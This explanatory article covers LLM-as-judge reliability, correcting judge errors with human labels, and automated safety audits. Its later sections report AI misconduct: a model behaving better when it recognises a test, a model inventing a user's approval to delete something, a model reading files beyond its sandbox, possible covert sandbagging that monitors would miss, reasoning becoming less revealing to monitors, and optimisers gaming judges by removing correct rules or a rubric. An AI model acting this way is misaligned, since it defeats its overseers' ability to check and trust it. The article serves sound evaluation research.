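The case for a panel goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judge models fall short of that ideal. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people.

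If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

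All nine judges agreed on 319 of the items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous agreement among models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of the 100 people, and some of the items were ambiguous. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

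The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every set of questions. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues, who proposed such panels in 2024, had compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat. The average can still be a reasonable baseline, because finding the best judge requires human labels that a developer may not have.

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Which model came closest to the human marks depended on the university and on the measure of agreement. Averaging the three models' marks worked about as well as using the best single model everywhere, so users didn't have to guess which model to choose.

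Averaging the three models' marks couldn't remove the mistakes they all made. The models gave too many middling marks, so a 10-point gap between two assignments shrank to about 3 points. They overrated the weakest work and underrated the best, by more than 11 points on average at each extreme. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

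The 63% probably overstates the overlap, because each assignment had only one official human mark. If a marker was unusually harsh, three models that marked the work correctly would all appear to have marked it too high. But harsh or lenient human markers can't easily explain why the models' marks were bunched so tightly in the middle.

Pairwise correlations can also hide the worst case for a panel, in which every member misses the same fault. Suppose three checkers review work with four faults. If the first misses faults 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4, then each misses half the faults, each pair shares one miss, and all three miss fault 1. If they instead miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, the individual miss rates and pairwise overlaps are the same, but no fault gets past all three.

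Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same problem. On a set of 330 open-ended maths problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. A vote can't select a correct answer that no model gave, so the highest accuracy any vote among these models could reach was 94.8%.

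The format of the question mattered a great deal. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, none defeated every model in multiple-choice form, but ten did when the models had to write their own answers. The multiple-choice tests in most of these studies may therefore miss a good deal of joint failure. (A panel of five models graded the written answers, so its own shared errors could have affected the count.)

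Chen did find a benefit from mixing models of matched quality. In one test, votes among three such models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best single model. When the models differed in quality, voting usually did worse than the best model in the group.

### Different developers and specialised judges

Buying a second judge model from another developer may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but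 the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the two checkers each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, and a team replaces one with a model from another developer. The correlation drops to 0.4, but the new model misses 15% of faults. The share that gets past both is now 0.015 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.357, or about 5.8%, up from 5.5%.

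The developer's name is also not a good guide to which models differ. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried selecting models by how they write. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after removing the effects of length and the characters used. Answers that compress well together have a similar structure.

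They then picked five-model panels whose members differed most on this measure and tested them on unrelated questions. By majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other panels of equally capable models. This reduction of about a tenth is the best result here for a mixed panel chosen without labels from the task. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because today's models are not very diverse.

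One might expect a judge built for a different purpose to make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on about 5,000 judgements with human labels. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost at least 16 times as much.

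Yet the two kinds of judge mostly made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong verdicts on graded scales in which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figure was 87%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better. When a decision model handled the easy cases and passed the rest to a language model, the combination gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the threshold for passing cases on was chosen in hindsight.

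Some of these "errors" are disputable, because several people had rated 72 of the 84 items and they disagreed on 62 of those. The one clear exception to the pattern was essays by English learners. On these, the Decider matched the human mark about half the time, as often as one human rater matched the others, while the language models matched it 14% to 30% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain this. Perplexity's model was trained mostly on a public collection of labelled datasets, so specialised training may sometimes produce a judge that makes different errors, but a buyer would have to test for it.

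### Looking for contradictions

All these measurements require the right answers, which a company running a live system usually doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without them. For example, an auditor could ask two models, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one of these claims is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the auditor can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

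The share of claim pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one is a guaranteed minimum for the error the models share. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check finds those 6. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That answer is consistent, so the check can't distinguish it from a correct one.

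After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the check could establish only 11 of those 37 percentage points.

The check becomes less effective as models become more consistent, because a model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. Suppose that two moderation models both mistake a news report for praise of an attack. Each will label the claim that the post praises the attack as true and the opposite claim as false, so the check will find no contradiction. The check also depends on pairs of claims that are exact opposites, which are easy to write about numbers but harder to write about whether a joke is hateful. It takes few resources and is worth running, but passing it is only weak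 evidence that the models are right.

### People as the second check

Human reviewers share errors too. Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In the emoji cases, human reviewers upheld the classifiers' mistake. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. That estimate is probably too high, because it treats the labels as random draws from a large pool, and reviewers who sit in one office and learned the rules from one trainer are likely to share more mistakes.

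A person checking a model is more useful if they miss different faults from the model, and there is some evidence that people do. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The human labels aren't necessarily right, but they contain information that another model's verdict lacks.

A fairly poor human reviewer can therefore be a better second check than a good model. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults, twice as many as the model, but the correlation between their misses is only 0.1. Then 3.2% of faults get past both (0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4), compared with 5.5% for the two models in the first example. The reviewer remains the better second check until the correlation reaches about 0.29. Automation bias raises the correlation when the reviewer reads the model's reasons first.

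The correlation between models' errors has to be measured, and the labels used to measure it can contain the same errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the judge models' biases, estimates of shared error that assume its labels are correct will be wrong without any visible sign. The paper offers tests for some of these problems, but every real panel it examined violated the assumptions behind its proposed correction.

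## Measuring a judge model against human labels

People can audit a judge model without rereading everything it has judged. Suppose a judge model has checked 10,000 of a chatbot's answers and rejected 1,200 as faulty. An auditor draws a few hundred of the 10,000 at random, and reviewers label each one faulty or sound without seeing the judge model's verdict. The auditor then compares the labels with the verdicts to estimate the judge model's hit rate (the share of faulty answers it rejects) and false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers it rejects), and uses both rates to correct the count of 1,200 for the judge model's errors.

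The sample has to be random because other selections contain an unusual mix of errors. User complaints, for example, include only the faults that users noticed. The reviewers have to label the sample without seeing the judge model's verdicts. Otherwise, automation bias may lead some of them to defer to the verdicts, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Who produced the labels also matters. The tests in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used 54 directories of code, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure agreement with another model, as the paper acknowledges.

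### Correcting the total

The answers that a judge model rejects are a mixture of real faults and false alarms. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and t the true share of faulty answers, then:

Rejection rate = H × t + F × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

True rate = (rejection rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. In the example, the judge model rejected 12% of the answers. If its hit rate is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.05, the true rate of faulty answers is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. Of the 1,200 rejected answers, about 740 were faulty and 460 were sound, and the judge model missed about 80 other faulty answers.

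Suppose the reviewers overlook some faults that the judge model caught. Those answers count as false alarms, because the judge model rejected them and the reviewers called them sound. If this raises the measured false-alarm rate to 0.09 and the hit rate stays the same, the corrected rate drops to 0.03/0.81, or about 3.7%. The reviewers were wrong about roughly four in every 100 answers they labelled sound, and this cut the estimate by more than half. The formula estimates how many faults the reviewers would have found if they had read everything, so it leaves out any kind of fault they consistently miss.

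Chance matters too. If the judge model rejects 5 out of 100 sound answers in the sample, its real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the corrected fault rate anywhere from about 11% down to 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. It is built on the variance of the corrected rate:

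Variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F)/s + t² × H(1 − H)/f] / (H − F)²

Here p is the rejection rate, N is the number of answers the judge model checked, and s and f are the numbers of sound and faulty answers with human labels. Dividing by (H − F)² magnifies every other uncertainty when the judge model is weak. When faults are rare, the term for the false-alarm rate dominates, so most of the labels should go to sound answers. With 500 labelled sound answers and 100 faulty ones, the estimate of 8.2% has a margin of about ±2.3 percentage points, compared with ±2.8 with 300 of each.

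But if reviewers labelled 600 random answers and ignored the judge model, the margin would also be about 2.2 points, so the judge model has not made the estimate more precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge model that is equally accurate on faulty and sound answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are faulty. When 8% are faulty, it must be right about 94% of the time. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots' answers, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it.

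### When the sample contains no faults

When failures are rare, an auditor may check hundreds of answers and find none. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 checks without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such checks.

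In the example, about 82 of the 8,800 answers that the judge model accepted are faulty. An auditor who read 300 of the accepted answers would have about a 6% chance of finding no faulty ones. The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss one in five, the limit rises to about 3.75/n.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge model. It ignores something that a random sample shows directly, which is the share of answers that people found faulty. Prediction-powered inference uses both. In the version that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe, the estimate is:

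Share of the sample that people label faulty + λ × (judge model's rejection rate on all answers − its rejection rate on the sample)

Suppose reviewers label 50 of 600 random answers faulty, or 8.3%. The judge model rejects 73 of the same 600, or 12.2%, compared with 12.0% of all the answers. This difference suggests that the sample contains slightly more faults than usual, so the estimate is lowered a little. The size of the adjustment depends on the weight λ. When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. The best value of λ is higher when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with those labels. In this example it is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 8.2% with a margin of about 1.6 points. Getting that margin from human labels alone would take nearly twice as many labels.

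The drawback of prediction-powered inference is that it needs a labelled sample from the same population as the answers under audit. Lee and colleagues show that it gives a biased result if a team reuses labels from a period when faults were more common. The correction formula still works with such labels as long as the judge's hit and false-alarm rates have not changed.

A judge model's error rates can differ greatly from one evaluated model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

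This happened because Mistral Large was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though it estimated the lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge model's error rates for each evaluated model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or differ between models. Someone auditing moderation has the same reason to measure error rates separately for each language.

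### Pass or fail

Before a release, a developer may only need to know whether the fault rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for the judge model's mistakes. If the limit is 10%, the judge model in the example would reject 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 13.5% of the answers from a chatbot exactly at the limit. The test then subtracts a margin for chance, including the uncertainty in the hit and false-alarm rates. With human labels on 500 sound and 100 faulty answers, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points, so the chatbot passes only if the judge model rejects fewer than 11.9% of its answers. The judge model rejected 12%, so the chatbot fails, even though its estimated fault rate is 8.2%.

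A model that exceeds the limit should pass the test no more than about 5% of the time, so the test may seem harsh. It stayed within that rate in experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. It beat a test based on human labels alone only when the judge model was good enough. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the models that should pass, but they don't show which of the judge model's error rates is causing problems.

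Feng and colleagues say their guarantee holds for finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. They also warn that the approximation can become less precise when failures are rare, which is when a safety test matters most. A developer who tries several judge models must choose between them using data separate from the test data, or a false pass becomes more likely.

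When human labels are scarce, a judge model's measured error rates can be implausible. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the fault rate and the judge model's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but makes the estimates steadier. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge model's confidence.

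### Why a judge model saves at most half the labels

When the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge model, using the judge model's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Dorner and colleagues proved that this limit holds for any unbiased method, however many verdicts the judge model gives, if those verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers.

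The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions. Comparing a with b makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the evaluated model gets 10 answers wrong out of 100, and the judge model also makes 10 mistakes. The judge model's mistakes would be most useful if it rejected all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Every accepted answer would then be right, and each of the 20 rejected answers would be equally likely to be right or wrong. Each rejected answer would have a variance of 0.25, so the total remaining variance would be 20 × 0.25 = 5. Without the judge model, each of the 100 answers has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 9. Each human label used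 with the judge model is therefore worth 9/5, or 1.8, labels used without it.

The general proof follows the same steps, with each verdict replaced by x, the probability that an answer with that verdict is right. The variance left is x(1 − x). Someone who guessed "right" with probability x would be wrong with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the variance. If the judge model is no better than the evaluated model, such guesses must be wrong at least 1 − b of the time on average (Dorner and colleagues prove this step separately), so the average variance left is at least (1 − b)/2. Without the judge model, the variance is b(1 − b). The judge model therefore reduces the variance by a factor of at most 2b, which can never exceed 2.

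Shared errors lower the limit much further. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the judge model gets every question wrong that the evaluated model gets wrong, plus some others. The judge then accepts all of the evaluated model's wrong answers and rejects only right ones. In that case it saves at most 11% of the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on two benchmarks. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. These models are old, but the theorem applies equally to new ones. It allows larger savings where the judge model is clearly better than the evaluated model, or where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, if the judge model makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four. The same mathematics applies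 to poorly trained human labellers whose work experts have to correct.

Another way to save labels is to choose carefully which items people read. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oncologist may charge up to $500 an hour for labelling. The paper's method draws 20 random samples of items and has people label the one on which the judge model's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. It estimated the judge model's correlation with people as accurately as random sampling did, with 32.5% fewer labels. The method works only if samples that are typical for the other models are also typical for people. That may be fine during development, but an auditor who wants evidence independent of the models has good reason to stay with random sampling.

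### What comparisons alone can't show

Some developers try to remove a judge model's bias without human labels. They fit a statistical model to its verdicts on pairs of answers, with a quality score for each answer and an extra term for the bias toward a feature such as length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this method can't separate quality from bias from the verdicts alone. If a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, the long one may be better by one unit of quality, or the two may be equally good and the judge model may have a length bias of one unit. More generally, adding any amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting the same amount from the bias leaves the predicted win rates unchanged.

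Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every possible value of the bias fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The software produces a "debiased" ranking only because the method assumes that length and quality are unrelated. If the longer answers are better, the correction wrongly penalises them. Order bias is an exception, because swapping the two answers reveals it.

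One solution is to label a few items and apply the correction only if it brings the ranking closer to the labels. With at least ten labelled items, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials. If the trials had been independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at 0.05%. Xu and colleagues claim only an upper limit of 6%, presumably because the trials reused the same few dozen sets of verdicts.

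The other solution needs no human labels. The developer writes a short and a long version of the same content, so any preference between them must be bias. This works only for features that a developer can change without changing the quality. The correction may also matter less for the best models. Of the fifteen judge models in the study, five cheaper ones improved substantially after correction, while the leading ones had no length bias to correct.

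### When the human labels are wrong

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that human labels, which all of the above treats as the truth, are often wrong. It cites the low agreement between people on MT-Bench and on another benchmark, AlpacaFarm, where agreement was 66%. In the paper's own test, people saw the same pairs of answers in both orders, and on hard questions their verdicts were inconsistent for 33% of the pairs. The best judge models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

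One proposed alternative is to test judge models for consistency, which needs no human labels. A judge model should make the same choice whichever order two answers appear in, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Across thirteen models, these measures correlated with scores on two established benchmarks at roughly 0.8 and 0.9. But one of those benchmarks relies on human labels, so the evidence for consistency testing depends partly on the labels it is meant to replace. A judge model that always chose the longer answer would also pass both tests.

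The case against human labels is strongest for questions of taste, such as which of two travel posts is better. Reviewers may disagree on these because their preferences differ, and an auditor should report the disagreement instead of forcing a single label. Where a rule or a fact settles the question, several reviewers can label each item separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. This removes careless mistakes, but not mistakes that all the reviewers make. It also takes time. Graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes per comparison on Feng, Wang and colleagues' harder set.

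Some cases are too hard for the available reviewers however long they take, such as a long proof or a post in a dialect none of them speaks. If the sample leaves these cases out, its error rates apply only to the easier ones, and Fiedler's biology example shows how badly error rates borrowed from other cases can mislead. Reviewers can sometimes settle a hard case by running code, using a proof checker or finding someone who speaks the dialect. An auditor can also plant known faults, but this measures the hit rate only for the kinds of fault people know how to plant.

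If reviewers can't decide whether some answers are faulty, the auditor has to report a range. Suppose that in a sample of 600, reviewers find 40 faulty answers and can't decide on 30 others. The fault rate in the sample is between 6.7% and 11.7%, depending on how many of the 30 are faulty. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't close this gap. The judge model's verdicts on the 30 can't close it either, because nobody has measured how often the model is wrong on cases like these.

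## How AI developers use models to test their own models

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it will deceive users, sabotage work or help with crimes, including in situations that nobody has written a test for. Developers increasingly use other models to look for such behaviour, a process Anthropic calls an automated behavioural audit. A judge model scores the results, so its errors can affect what the public learns about the tested model's safety, and possibly whether the developer releases that model.

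### From scenario to score

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for these audits, in October 2025. Anthropic used it to study questions such as whether a model that finds evidence of wrongdoing at a company will report it to outsiders without being asked.

A researcher starts by describing a scenario in plain language. In one scenario, the evaluated model works for a fictional company and has a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and there is evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. An auditor model turns the description into a conversation. It writes the evaluated model's standing instructions, plays the user, invents tools such as an email account, and makes up the results when the evaluated model uses them. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for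 qualities such as deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Reading the transcripts matters because a score doesn't show why a model behaved as it did. In whistleblowing tests, some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that these models were following a familiar plot more than trying to prevent harm.

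Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded Petri from 111 scenarios in the first version to 181. Two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every scenario once, producing 362 transcripts for each evaluated model. Judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then scored each transcript. Using all three reduces the influence of any one judge's bias toward its own developer's models, but it does not reduce the influence of errors they share.

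A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor model's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand. Together, these changes led to a median 47% reduction in signs that Claude models had recognised the test, although this figure covers only cases in which a model mentioned the test.

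To make the tests more realistic, the researchers had moved the opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Some models seem to have missed these opportunities as a result, which is probably part of why several models' scores for drastic, unrequested action fell. A low score can therefore mean either that a model did not act on an opportunity it detected or that it did not detect one.

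### Agreement with human scores

Petri searches broadly for problems, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might provoke it, and plays them out with the evaluated model. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this probably helped both models. The sample was also small. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93, and each of the 12 behaviours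 had only three or four transcripts. The test supports using Opus 4.1 as a judge in general, but it can't show how well the model recognises a particular behaviour, such as self-preservation.

In a second test, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed each of ten models to display an odd behaviour and checked whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary ones. Bloom succeeded for nine. The tenth behaviour was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to display just as much, so there was no difference for Bloom to find. But a behaviour that a model has been instructed to display is probably easier to find than a rare fault that nobody put there.

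The choice of auditor model also made a large difference. One model was instructed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. With most auditors, it scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model. With GPT-5 as the auditor and the same judge model, the gap was 1 point, because GPT-5 had barely provoked the behaviour and the judge had little to detect. Human labels can't correct this kind of error, because they only measure how well the judge reads the transcripts it receives.

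### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public. The system card describes about 4,100 audit sessions for each evaluated model, based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In many sessions the evaluated model could use real tools on isolated computers, so the auditor did not have to invent every tool result.

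Anthropic's main comparison of the models' behaviour relies on a judge model, which rated Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic had called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" based on the same kind of audit. Models also produced the figures for cheating during training and for misconduct by the models while Anthropic's staff were using them.

Other results don't depend on a judge model. Some of the tests for chemical and biological risks involved people, and in the tests of attacks on web browsing, a program checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, despite the improvement over Mythos 5 in the audit. People at Anthropic therefore had to weigh the judge's score against other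 evidence in the overall assessment.

Experts read "hundreds of transcripts", while the investigation generated tens of thousands. They picked transcripts in several ways, which is sensible when looking for problems but doesn't give an error rate for the judge model. A random sample of a few hundred would probably have missed the rarest problems too, since Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, it needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user giving it. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of audit sessions to characterise well.

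Anthropic used Mythos 5 for much of its testing of the model's successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was the judge, and it also played the users and tools, alternating with a version of itself trained only to be helpful. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether Mythos 5.1 had gained from cheating during training. A predecessor may miss faults that it shares with its successor, and Anthropic doesn't report how the audit scores would change with another developer's model as the judge. It did find that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. That doesn't affect this audit, which Mythos 5 judged, but it would matter if Mythos 5.1 judged its own successor.

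Mythos 5 also reviewed a draft of the alignment assessment. Anthropic gave the model access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. The review called the draft accurate but listed several omissions, including two observations that staff had grouped with an incident described in the report. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe these two observations and considered them less concerning. Anthropic had included a similar review in a system card in June.

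Publishing the objections was useful because readers would not otherwise have known about the two observations. But Anthropic wrote the question and controlled what the reviewer could see, and nobody outside the company can ask Mythos 5 what else it found. The review is closer to extra proofreading than to an audit in the sense used here.

People outside Anthropic found problems that the automated audit had missed. One partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with access to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model neither hid its actions nor altered anything outside the test. Still, the partner had also missed the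 first case, and found it only because it had kept the records and knew what to search for.

Anthropic says that most sessions in its audit are in English, and that few cover very long tasks or several models working together. These gaps are serious because Anthropic uses its models for long tasks with many agents.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely.

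The number of flags depends on both how the model behaves and what a monitor can detect. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so a real improvement in behavior probably explains at least part of the drop.

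According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI wrote that if Astra covertly underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that it was already doing this on some safety-related tasks. His worry doesn't establish that it was, but if OpenAI would likely miss it, finding no cases is weak evidence that it wasn't.

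Models also wrote some of the tests. OpenAI used attacker models, such as GPT-Red, to write prompts that try to make a model break its rules. It also uses such attackers in training, which makes the model better at resisting those attackers. To check whether the resistance extended to other attackers, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker that had not been used to produce the training data.

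Ordinary mistakes can distort results too. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test three weeks after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Gray Swan, a company that tests Claude models' resistance to attacks, found that it had mislabelled some runs in earlier system cards as "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before answering. A person had to notice these errors, and a better judge model would not have prevented them.

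### When the score also trains the model

A judge model's mistakes do more damage when developers use its scores to choose between versions of a model or to train one through reinforcement learning. This form of training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

Even random errors in a judge model's scores cause a problem when a developer uses them to pick the best version of a model. The version with the highest score usually has both high quality and a lucky error. Suppose the judge's errors vary as much as the versions' quality does. The top score will then overstate quality by about 1.1 standard deviations on average if the developer picks from 10 versions, and by about 2.3 if the developer picks from 1,000. The best of 1,000 will still be a better model, on average, than the best of 10.

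Consistent errors are worse, because a model can learn to exploit them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026), the engineer Vansh Wahi describes systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. This changed the instructions rather than the models, but selection by score works the same way for both.

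One judge favoured explanations that contained certain terms. The optimising model added those terms to every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, although the system had become no more precise at identifying defects. In another case, a contract was labelled compliant because of a data error, although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimising model removed the correct tax rules from the instructions so that the results would match the label.

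One failure involved a judge model that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimising model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving ratings and the software filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's own ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the version with no rubric.

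Four attempts to improve this judge by rewriting its rubric failed. Making it give its reasons before its score worked better, but the evidence is weak. With this change, the judge matched the reference score for 28 of 54 code directories, compared with 25 under the original instructions, and a model had produced most of the reference scores.

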